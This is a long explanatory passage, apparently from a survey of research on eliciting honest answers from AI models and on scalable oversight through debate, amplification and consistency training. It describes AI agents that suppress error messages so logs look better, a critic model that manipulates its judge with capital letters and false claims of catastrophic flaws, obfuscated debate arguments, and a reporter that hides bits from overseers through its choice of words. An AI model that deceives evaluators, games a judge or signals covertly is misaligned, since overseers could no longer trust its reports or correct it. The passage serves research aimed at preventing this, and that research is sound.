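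Statisticians have similar rules for rewarding honest probabilities. For example, a forecaster might lose the square of the gap between her stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for sun and 0 for no sun. If she believes the chance of sun is 70 percent, she expects to lose 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain of sun. These rules only work if somebody later learns the outcome. They also assume that the forecaster wants the reward and will receive it. But ELK needs an agent that stays honest after training, when nobody rewards each answer.

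### When the evaluator makes learnable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues next add an evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator decides which answer is right, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it gives the same answer and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always gives the evaluator's answer an evaluation simulator. This generalises the ELK report's human simulator, since the evaluator could be a person or a computer program.

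A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose the sun is shining on 80 percent of warm, dry, windy days, but the evaluator associates wind with bad weather and judges 90 percent of them "not sunny". The agent receives an average reward of 0.1 for answering "sunny" and 0.9 for "not sunny". It therefore maximises its reward by answering "not sunny", even though it believes the sun is probably shining.

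Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. Such an agent always gives the answer with the highest expected reward, which in these cases is not its best guess about the truth.

This definition of a learnable mistake is fairly demanding. If the evaluator decided "not sunny" for only 40 percent of the windy reports, "sunny" would earn 0.6 and the honest answer would still be best. Her overall error rate matters less than whether the agent can recognise a group of cases that she usually gets wrong, such as rooms with a chair hidden behind a table. The theorem's conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because an honest agent must give only honest answers, so an agent that deceives people only about windy days counts as dishonest.

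### When every training answer is correct

Developers might avoid this by training only on questions that the evaluator gets right. Suppose they use a human engineer's verdicts to train a model to judge whether programs are correct. They give her 300 working programs and 200 with obvious bugs, and she judges all 500 correctly. After training, people use the model on 50 programs with bugs too subtle for her to notice.

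| Programs | Engineer's verdict | Honest policy | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 that work (training) | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 200 with obvious bugs (training) | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 50 with subtle bugs (after training) | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

Both policies score 500 out of 500 in training. Afterwards, the honest policy catches all 50 subtle bugs and the simulator catches none. Training on five million more programs of the first two kinds would not distinguish them. If the developers added programs with subtle bugs and used the engineer's verdicts, her mistakes could be learned from the data, and training would favour the simulator.

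Theorem 5.2 generalises the example. It concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. If training is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof has four steps:

1. Consider two goals an agent might have. One is to give the most probable true answer, and the other is to give the evaluator's answer.
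2. Because the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, any policy that is best for one goal there is also best for the other. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity.
3. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly under all conditions therefore earns the highest possible reward in training, so training may produce it.
4. Under conditions where the evaluator is mistaken, that agent repeats the mistake.

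The same reasoning applies to any two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

### What the theorems leave open

In Theorem 5.2, training is "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. Optimists about generalization dispute that training is indifferent, since they expect it to favour honest agents even when the simulator scores equally well. If someone proved that the usual training algorithm has this bias, Theorem 5.2 would no longer apply to it.

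The theorem also gives no probability of failure. Its claim that training "may produce" the simulator would be true whether this happened in one training run in a million or in nearly all of them. Developers who could accept a small risk would need an estimate of how likely failure is.

The result applies to training that depends only on what an agent does, not to methods that examine how a network computes its answers. Friedl and colleagues don't propose a solution, but they suggest providing feedback with tools that interpret a network's internals.

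The theorems also assume that each question asks for the value of one variable, such as whether a program is correct. They do not cover questions about the causal structure of the world, such as which parts of a program affect which others. Neither the theorems nor the definition of honesty accounts for ontology mismatch.

Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also require that an answer not affect anything else the reward depends on. A report about yesterday's sunshine meets this condition, but a prediction that a bank will fail may not, because customers who hear it may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

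One generous assumption is that the evaluator's verdicts are the best guesses anyone with an accurate picture of the world could make from what she observes. A real evaluator may also misunderstand the evidence, as the second referee did.

### Feedback from people who see part of what happened

The weather reporter only answers questions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves related results about AI systems that take actions people only partly see.

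In their setting, a person compares records of two attempts at a task and chooses the one she thinks went better. Let V(o) be the value she expects an attempt to have had after she sees record o. She prefers o to o′ with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(V(o) − V(o′)))),

where β is a positive number that measures how reliably she picks the one with the higher expected value. Standard training assumes that she saw everything that happened. With enough comparisons, and if each course of events always produces the same record, it learns V up to a constant. It then optimises the system for how good its attempts look to her.

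One example is an AI agent that sets up software on a computer. It has installed the drivers for a graphics chip and can now try to install the CUDA package, an attempt that succeeds half the time. The evaluator reads a log of what happened, but the agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

The evaluator values the drivers alone at 1 and the drivers with CUDA at 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the value is −4, or −5 if the agent hides the failure. When the log does not mention CUDA, she thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried to install it and that it hid a failure, so she values the outcome at (1 − 5)/2 = −2.

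| What the agent does next | If CUDA installs | If it fails | True average | Average as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries and logs errors | 11 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 11 | −5, but looks like −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the drivers | – | – | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The best policy logs errors, but standard training selects one that hides them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, the agent's behaviour looks better to the evaluator and leads her to overestimate its value more, here by 1.5 on average. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

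The evaluator can remove the incentive to hide errors by being more suspicious. The incentive disappears once she values a silent log below −4, which happens when she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is greater than five in six.

Suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs only 10 percent of the time, and the evaluator is 90 percent sure that silence conceals a failure. The best policy is now to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the evaluator sees a silent log and estimates its value at −4.4. Trying openly is worth −2.5 on average, and she estimates that correctly, so training selects it. To show that it is not hiding anything, the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that a policy makes the evaluator underestimate the agent less but gives her a worse result.

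They prove that, when each course of events always produces the same record, at least one of these two problems must occur whenever training selects a policy that is worse than the best one. A policy's average apparent value minus its average true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher than the best policy's, or its average underestimate must be lower.

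Changing how the evaluator judges the records doesn't always help. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example that works like a cleaning robot choosing whether to leave a room untidy (worth 5), sweep the dirt under a rug (worth 0), or try to clean the room properly (worth 10). Cleaning fails a tenth of the time and leaves the room untidy. A clean room and one with dirt under the rug look the same to the evaluator, so she must give them the same score. If she scores tidy-looking rooms higher, the robot gets the highest average score by using the rug, because that always makes the room look tidy. If she scores untidy rooms higher, it gets the highest score by leaving the room untidy. No way of scoring what she sees makes proper cleaning the single best option.

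An evaluator who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average. If she knew that the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides errors, she would recognise every silent log as a failure worth −5 and value the policy correctly. Lang and colleagues consider the assumption that she knows the policy unrealistic, since an evaluator usually doesn't know which policy produced the record.

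### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Developers could instead take the evaluator's beliefs into account when they interpret her feedback. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training chose the wrong policy in four settings, and the corrected method found the best policy in three of them.

It failed in the example where CUDA installs half the time. A successful installation produces the same log message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks these two cases are equally likely, her feedback fits the true values, which are 11 for each. It also fits values of 1 for a success without suppressed errors and 21 for a success with them, because the average is still 11. Under those values, hiding errors would be the better policy, and no amount of feedback could rule them out. One of the three successful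 settings had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

Two sets of values fit the same feedback if the average difference between them, under the evaluator's beliefs, is the same after every record she could see. When each set must also come from adding up rewards for individual steps, they may be able to differ only by a constant. In that case the feedback identifies the best policy, because adding a constant does not change which policy is best. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred values.

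Their method requires a probability for every possible course of events, and people don't form beliefs in that much detail. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that an evaluator thinks in terms of a limited number of features. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators watching the video thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. If developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have treated the evaluators' feedback as a reward for grasping.

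For example, suppose an evaluator cares about whether the hand grasps the ball and how smoothly it moves. She gives one video 7 points because she believes the hand grasped the ball and moved half as smoothly as possible. She gives another 2 points because she believes the hand missed but moved perfectly smoothly. The second score implies that perfect smoothness is worth 2 points. The first then implies that grasping is worth 6, since 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7. If the hand in the first video actually missed, that attempt deserves only 1 point.

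This works only if the developers get sufficiently varied feedback. If the evaluator believed that every video showed a successful grasp and half-smooth movement, the developers would know only that the combination was worth 7. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting multiples of her beliefs about the records can produce every combination of features that can occur.

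This correction recovers what the evaluator values, but not what happened. Developers can give the first video 1 point only if they already know that the hand missed the ball. Lang and Forré assume that the features of each attempt are known, but people lack that knowledge when the relevant facts are inaccessible.

Developers are also unlikely to know exactly which features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré show that developers can use a different set if a linear translation turns it into the evaluator's features in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest looking for such a set in the internal representations of large AI models trained on broad data. This proposal is preliminary, and it would require developers to examine a model's internals as well as its answers.

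## Extending what people can check with amplification and debate

Iterated amplification and debate are methods that use AI systems to help people find out what happened when nobody knows. Correcting for an evaluator's beliefs does not help in that case. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Filan in 2021 that the two methods are closely related. Both aim to replace a question that is too hard for a person to judge with smaller ones that a person can judge.

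### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of the current model, and developers train the next model on the results. A round has five steps:

1. A person receives a question that the current model cannot answer well.
2. She splits it into smaller questions and gives each one to a copy of the model.
3. She combines the replies into an answer.
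4. After many such questions, developers train a new model to give the combined answers directly.
5. The new model replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

Suppose the question is whether a town's reservoir would last from June through August without rain. One copy reports that the reservoir holds 900 million litres, another that the town uses 8 million a day, and a third that 1 million a day evaporates. The person divides 900 by 9 and concludes that the water would last 100 days, longer than the 92 days of summer.

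The amount of work behind each answer grows quickly with each round. Suppose the first model imitates what one person can do in ten minutes, and the person always uses ten copies of the latest model. If training reproduces the answers accurately, the second model does the work of 11 such people and the third does the work of 111. Nobody has to follow the whole calculation, so people can use what they learned in one round to check more in the next.

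### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to argue against each other:

1. Two models receive a question or a proposed action.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and developers train the models on the result.

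In a debate about the reservoir, one model might repeat the estimate of 100 days. Its opponent could reply that silt fills a third of the reservoir and cite a depth survey. The judge can settle the debate by reading the survey, without redoing the rest of the estimate. If false claims are usually easier to attack than true ones, training should favour debaters who tell the truth.

Irving and colleagues supported this hope with a result from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. They showed that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited time could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a modest amount of memory, but it may need an enormous amount of time.

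### Knowledge that smaller questions may never produce

In 2020 Christiano called amplification by far the best concrete alignment strategy to scale up. He thought it dealt with some of the obvious gaps between people and the models they train, such as speed, size and experience. But he doubted that amplification or debate alone would be enough. He expected models to have some knowledge that amplification would never produce, so models trained on its results would not learn to report it.

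Intuition built from many past predictions is a good test of this claim. One of Christiano's examples is the sense that one tower of cards is more stable than another. Suppose a model trained on a million towers picks the sturdier of two 95 percent of the time. A person working with copies of a simpler model could ask them how far each card leans and how wide each base is, then combine the answers using rules she understands. If those rules pick the right tower only 75 percent of the time, her answer lacks some of the information the first model uses. The model acquired that information through many small adjustments during training, and there may be no argument for them except that they improved its predictions.

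She could rely on the model's record instead. This works for card towers, because anyone can see which one falls. But suppose a model predicts a supplier's prices very well, and part of its internal activity tracks whether the supplier is lying. Its record is a reason to trust its next price prediction, but doesn't show that this activity represents lying, so she still can't find out whether the supplier is lying now.

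Wei Dai asked Christiano for more examples of knowledge that amplification would never produce. Christiano answered that whether an action leaves people in a good position may depend on whether someone is manipulating them or which technologies are valuable. A model's judgments about these questions might depend on internal features validated only by trial and error.

Christiano called the gap between accessible and inaccessible knowledge an "obstruction". In his sense, an obstruction divides possible models into a weaker and a stronger group, and amplifying a model from the weaker group never gives a result as good as any model in the stronger group. More rounds of amplification do not help, because each one starts and ends in the weaker group.

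For example, suppose a woman watches a light that flashes red or green once a second and then says whether she likes the pattern. Nobody can predict her reaction without showing her the pattern. If each session lasts 100 seconds, no number of sessions will reveal whether she likes a particular pattern of 101 flashes. This limit would matter if her reactions contained information needed for accurate predictions about more than her taste in lights, because a system that had this information could outcompete one that did not.

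Dai also asked whether Christiano had become more pessimistic about amplification. Christiano said he had not. He was trying to identify the hard cases for amplification, which he suspected would also be hard for other approaches to alignment.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can fail even when people can check every step of an argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests in which people played the debaters and the judges. The debaters argued about physics problems. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easier physics question wrong.

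The researchers found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited its argument. With AI debaters, developers could save a copy of the model when it made the statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy would not know how the debate had continued, so its answers could expose a change of meaning.

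They found no solution to what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can locate the mistake. They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors efficiently. A dishonest debater could still claim that it is prime by arguing that no factor lies between 2 and some number X, and none lies between X and the number's square root. One of these claims must be false. If an honest debater could always tell which one, they could use this ability to find a factor.

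A debater can construct such arguments with a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues for two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She then splits both claims in the same way, and repeats. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has less than a 10 percent chance of finding it.

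The honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Every step the judge checks in the correct argument will be right, but so will almost every step she checks in the flawed one. One reader suggested debating whether the argument had been built to hide a mistake. But an expert who has worked on many physics problems might suspect this only because the approach feels messy, which a judge can't easily check.

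Barnes and Christiano accepted that the RSA argument itself might not fool a judge, because a search for factors looks so different from an ordinary proof. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and could not tell them from honest ones. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for mistakes or robust enough to hold up despite a few. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments.

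Amplification has a similar weakness. A person may split a question into parts that the model cannot answer, and the combined answer may look the same as one built from parts it can answer. She might have to examine every step to tell the two apart.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that an honest opponent does not need to find the mistake. A prover defends an answer, and an estimator says how likely various claims are to be true:

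1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the main claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the main claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover gains if these new probabilities show an error in the direction it named, and loses if they show one in the other direction.
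5. The prover chooses a subclaim, which becomes the main claim for the next round.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the estimator puts the chance that a program works at 90 percent. To argue that this is too high, the prover splits the claim into two subclaims that must both be true for the program to work. If the estimator then puts the chance that both are true at 64 percent, the prover's reward is proportional to the 26-percentage-point gap.

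Now suppose the prover defends a false claim by splitting it into eight subclaims, and neither side can tell which one is false. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a one-in-eight chance of being false. This implies that the main claim is false, which is consistent with an earlier estimate of zero for the main claim's probability. Whichever subclaim the prover chooses is probably true, but the estimator has already given it a seven-in-eight chance of being true, so the prover can gain very little by choosing it.

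Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. In both, d is the number of levels in the argument, and ρ measures how sensitive its conclusions are to errors in the subclaims. The first result is that if an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is not too sensitive to such errors, it can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on almost every question, whatever the estimator does.

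The second result applies to any prover, honest or not. Some estimator can limit its average reward to

P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P(correct) is how often the prover's answers are right and η is a small margin. If ρ is 2 and d is 3, an honest prover can expect at least 1/16, or 0.0625. A prover that is right 60 percent of the time can get at most 0.0375 plus the margin. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but the bound on how much more does not depend on how hard the subclaims are. It does grow quickly with their number, by a factor of at least eight for each extra subclaim, so the prover must use only a few at a time.

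The first result depends on a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in an earlier version's definition of ρ-stability.

For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Overturning 10 of the 40 would remove the majority. If someone picks those 10 at random, each of the 40 studies has a one-in-four chance of being overturned, but the majority is always lost, so ρ is 4. A chain of ten essential steps is less stable. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 10.

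If a prover has only very sensitive arguments for a true claim, the estimator may still win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the rules cannot distinguish true from false arguments of that kind. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a language that computers can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

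The theorem addresses obfuscated arguments more directly than it addresses Christiano's worry about intuition. It guarantees success only if the prover can break its answer into claims that it can resolve and that end in something a person can judge. A model that can detect when a supplier is lying may not be able to break down its answer in this way.

The proof also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds almost as well as possible to the prover and the prover does almost as well as it can given that response. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still reported misaligned incentives.

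### Letting human judgement set the prior

Debate is best suited to knowledge that a model could justify step by step. Barnes and Christiano were considering another approach, called learning the prior or imitative generalization, for knowledge that comes from patterns in data. A prior is a judgement of how plausible an explanation is before anyone looks at the data. In imitative generalization, people make this judgement instead of leaving it to the algorithm's inductive bias, as ordinary training does.

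The algorithm searches for an account of the world, z, that people can read. It looks for the z with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

P(z) is how plausible people find the account. The other term measures how well people who have read the account can predict each known answer yᵢ from its question xᵢ. Developers then use the best account to answer new questions, either by asking people to apply it or by training a model to imitate people applying it.

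Suppose that in a set of 1,000 photographs, the edible mushrooms are in woodland and the poisonous ones are on a laboratory bench. An ordinary network might learn to classify any mushroom on a bench as poisonous. In imitative generalization, "mushrooms on benches are poisonous" and "mushrooms with white gills and a ring are poisonous" might predict the labels equally well, but people's judgments of how plausible each rule is also count. If people think the bench rule has a one-in-a-million chance of being right and the gill rule has a one-in-a-hundred chance, the gill rule is favored by a factor of 10,000. The gill rule is also more likely to work on a mushroom in someone's kitchen.

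A written account of a model's knowledge could let people use some of its intuitions without a step-by-step argument for each prediction. The account could contain thousands of small regularities, and people could use amplification or debate to help them judge and apply it. But people have to be able to understand the account, and a model's knowledge may not fit into readable notes.

In 2021 Christiano wrote that the account would sometimes have to include neural networks to translate between a model's thinking and human language. People could not judge such a network by reading it. They would have to train it, and it might learn to produce the translations people expect instead of honest ones. He thought this would bring back many of the difficulties of the simpler approach of training a model on questions people can answer. He still believed a solution would need something like amplification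 and imitative generalization, but expected it to resemble the simpler approach more than he had first thought.

### Experiments with debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen and Kenton and their team tested whether debate makes a judge harder to fool. They trained language models on competition mathematics. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a third judged whether it was correct. For comparison, they also trained a model whose solutions went straight to the judge. They knew the right answers, so they could measure how often each model's solutions were actually correct.

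Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and then fell as the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and levelled off. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the best accuracy from training with the judge alone and the best from training with the correct answers. If those two accuracies were 60 and 80 percent, for example, debate would reach 69 percent.

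The critic also learned to manipulate the judge with bold type, capital letters and insistent claims that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Accuracy collapsed in early runs that had no limit on the length of the critic's visible criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton limited the length, but worry that this could also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

An experiment with human judges found more modest evidence that debate helps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they saw a debate (p = 0.028, so a difference this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect). Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which the paper claims shows that the benefit carried over. But the p-value for that comparison was 1.0, so it is not evidence of transfer.

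The results for AI judges were mixed. In one version of the experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell with debate from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, but the evidence for that fall was weaker (p = 0.068).

The judge's ability also seems to matter. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case without an opponent. On tasks in code, logic and mathematics, debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. This held for three pairs of models, including one in which Claude Opus 4.6 debated and the weaker Opus 4.5 judged.

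A judge above that level may still fall too far behind the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a fixed gap in skill between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but all four games succeeded less often as that system became stronger.

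## Training methods meant to make honest answers win

Amplification and debate are meant to provide a better evaluator for training. Other proposals assume that the evaluator will miss some things, and are meant to change which model results from training.

Many of these methods are attempts to fix a strategy that *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* calls naive, in which developers train an AI system only on questions that people can answer reliably and hope that it will answer the rest honestly.

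### Two heads that have to agree

Christiano proposed a fix in 2021. He used made-up figures of a trillion bits (N) for the world-model, 1,000 bits for predicting human answers and 10,000 bits for translating honestly.

Christiano noticed that the honest model specifies how to use language twice, once in its translator and once in its description of people. The instrumental policy avoids this duplication by describing people and deriving the language from that description. Christiano wanted to reverse this by describing the language and deriving much of the description of people from it.

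His model has one world-model and two output parts, called heads. One head gives the honest answer and the other predicts what a person would answer. Training fills in the model in two stages:

1. It specifies both heads and half of the world-model, leaving out all the facts about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. It fills in the other half, considering only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions. This takes N/2 − 10,000 bits.

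The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the instrumental policy.

The saving in stage 2 comes from ruling out possibilities. Picking one person out of 16 takes four bits, because 2⁴ = 16. If the person has to speak French and only two of the 16 do, one bit is enough, so the condition saves three bits. In Christiano's example, the honest head already uses language correctly. Requiring the heads to agree therefore rules out every version of the world-model in which people use language incorrectly. He supposed that only one version in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ would meet this requirement, which saves 10,000 bits and so offsets the bits needed to specify the honest head.

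This assumes that people in a randomly chosen world-model are no more likely to use language correctly than a randomly chosen translator. Christiano gave a deliberately silly exception, a world-model that simulates physics from the Big Bang until creatures with language take over. Nearly all of those creatures might use language correctly, in which case the condition would save very little. He thought such cases wouldn't be a problem if developers combined the method with amplification.

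Training this way could also be slow. For every candidate first stage, the algorithm would have to work out how many second stages make the heads agree, which is one hard optimisation inside another. Christiano was fairly optimistic that the algorithm could instead alternate small updates to the two stages. Developers already do something similar with generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other.

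### Labels from a more careful process

Agreement between the heads only makes honesty do as well as the instrumental policy. To give honesty an advantage, Christiano added two ways of labelling the training questions. In the simple process, a person on the scene says what is happening. In the complex process, evaluators collect camera footage, answers from many people and records from computer programs, and get help from AI systems before they answer.

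Developers then make two datasets. The small one contains only questions that the simple process gets right. The large one adds perhaps 10% more questions, on which the complex process showed that the simple process was wrong. The main head, which people will use after training, has to fit the large dataset. The check head only has to agree with the main head on the small dataset.

Either head could learn a different behavior from the one Christiano intended. Each could answer honestly (10,000 bits), predict the simple process (1,000 bits) or predict the complex process (2,000 bits).

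| Main head | Check head | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts simple process | N + 11,000 − 10,000 = N + 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts complex process | N + 12,000 − 10,000 = N + 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | N + 10,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Honest | N + 12,000 − 10,000 = N + 2,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Predicts complex process | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Predicts simple process | At least N + 2,000, minus what agreement saves |
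| Predicts simple process | Any | Does not fit the large dataset |

Two identical heads need only one description, but they always agree, so the condition saves no bits. The shortest pair has an honest main head and a check head that predicts the simple process, as long as agreement between the two labelling processes saves less than 1,000 bits. Christiano thought this plausible because the two processes would usually give the same answer.

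He called his assumptions "somewhat-heroic". One is that predicting the complex process takes more bits than predicting the simple one. He hoped this would be true if the complex process used AI assistants, because a model can't easily simulate other models as large as itself.

The method also needs training answers that match the honest ones, since even a few predictable mistakes would favour the instrumental policy. Christiano suggested asking the model to explain how the evaluator might have gone wrong, and not training on a judgement if the explanation was plausible. A model might invent such explanations, which this training would neither penalise nor favour.

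### How a dishonest model could use the same savings

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger tested the method as a contest. A defender proposes a rule for how training ranks models, and an attacker looks for a dishonest model that ranks at least as high as the honest one.

One attack works because a model can impose any condition on its second stage, and doing so adds only the bits needed to state the condition. A dishonest model could require its world-model to be logically consistent, which rules out many world-models and saves a lot of bits. The defender can add the same requirement to the honest model, but the savings from consistency may overlap with the savings from agreement between the heads. Suppose consistency alone saves 50,000 bits, and consistency and agreement together save 56,000. Agreement then saves only 6,000 more bits, while the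 honest translator takes 10,000, so the dishonest model is 4,000 bits shorter.

In a more serious attack, a dishonest model could require its second stage to predict one part of each training input from another, such as the end of a video from its beginning. This might determine most of the world-model, including how people talk, so that agreement between the heads would save almost nothing. Hubinger thought this attack probably defeated Christiano's original version.

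He suggested checking for agreement on all possible inputs, not only the training inputs. To use the same trick, the attacker would then need a rule for telling real inputs from impossible ones, and that rule might be about as complicated as the world-model itself.

But people can't answer every question, so the heads should only have to agree on questions that a person ought to understand. If the model decides which questions those are by consulting its own description of people, it can describe them as understanding nothing. The heads then never have to agree, and the saving disappears. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it was basically fatal to the repaired version. One fix might be to require agreement on a fixed set of basic facts, chosen without reference to the model's description of people. He thought finding such a set did not seem very difficult, but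 he did not supply one.

The second stage could also make agreement easier by changing what people do. It might take many bits to describe how someone who had lived for a million years would answer questions. If the model describes people who never choose to live that long, it can leave those answers out. Christiano suggested adjusting the training so it would not reward changes that simplify the world in this way. Hubinger found a version that gave the honest model a factor-of-two advantage over this trick, and thought that repeating the procedure might increase the factor.

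Both men analysed the method without training a network. Christiano thought his specific suggestions were relatively unlikely to hold up over the long term. Hubinger came away more hopeful about the general approach because he thought researchers had explored only a small fraction of the possible training methods.

### Using an earlier model to check the next one

Christiano had listed several simpler ideas in 2020, besides favouring models that use little computation. One relies on gradual change. A weak model may answer honestly because it knows too little about its training to do anything else. If so, developers could use it to check a slightly stronger model, and that one to check the next. Christiano found approaches based on continuity "pretty brittle" and worried that people would become optimistic about them before anyone could test them. He was a little more hopeful about comparing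 what successive models do than about assuming that their inner workings change smoothly.

Entrants in the ELK contest developed the idea further. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes. Some winners proposed training a sequence of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, because updating an honest reporter to suit a slightly different predictor might take fewer changes than turning it into a human simulator.

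The objection is that a predictor can begin to use a new way of representing the world while its predictions change only slightly. Suppose a predictor for the Game of Life tracks moving objects, as people do, so an honest reporter can translate them easily. The predictor then starts to track individual cells as well, and gives the cell-based prediction a weight of 1 percent. The reporter needs a whole new translator to stay honest about the cell-based part, even though that part hardly affects the predictions yet. If a human simulator is much shorter than the new translator, training will add the simulator instead. As the cell-based prediction gains weight, more of the reporter's answers will come from the human simulator.

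### Hiding what the instrumental policy needs

Christiano did not want to rely on a capable model staying ignorant of people or of its own training. He preferred to defeat the instrumental policy with randomness that the model could not see, or with a smarter agent that it could not simulate. Some prize entries tried to hide from the reporter what the evaluators had seen. In one design, another network compresses the predictor's internal state into a short summary. The summary has to contain enough to answer many questions about the diamond and its surroundings, but too little to reconstruct the camera footage. A reporter that reads only the summary would then have difficulty working out what a person watching the footage would believe.

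The Alignment Research Center replied that the compressing network could do the human simulation itself, working out what a person would conclude from the footage and putting only that in the summary. That summary could be shorter than an honest one, because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. Finding the best summary might also take too much computation, since the simplest way is to list every possible world. The Center expected a real compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

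Developers could instead remove random parts of the input, so that the reporter could not determine whether the evaluator had seen a crucial clue. A modified human simulator could still give the best answer given that uncertainty, and could also account for developers training only on questions that evaluators feel confident about.

### Demanding consistent answers

People often catch liars by asking more questions. Christiano suggested putting the same questions to two models that can't communicate, since the truth might be the easiest story for them to agree on. He thought this scheme was unlikely to work but saw many related possibilities, such as checking for consistency between models from different points in training.

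Two human simulators can also agree without communicating. If they watch the same footage of a diamond that has been replaced by a picture, both can work out that a person would think the diamond was safe. Their answers to further questions will be consistent too, because both describe what that person would believe. The Alignment Research Center makes the same objection to training many reporters and keeping those that agree. That method can help only if some of the reporters are already honest.

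A more elaborate proposal rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI system work out the predictor's internal state. A reporter that only describes what people would see leaves out the theft, so an honest reporter's answers should help more.

A reporter can pass on information without telling people the truth. It could convey one bit by choosing between "The diamond is in the vault" and "The vault contains the diamond" according to an agreed code, and people would notice nothing odd. Developers can block this by allowing only "yes" and "no" as answers, and by asking related questions to check that the answers are consistent.

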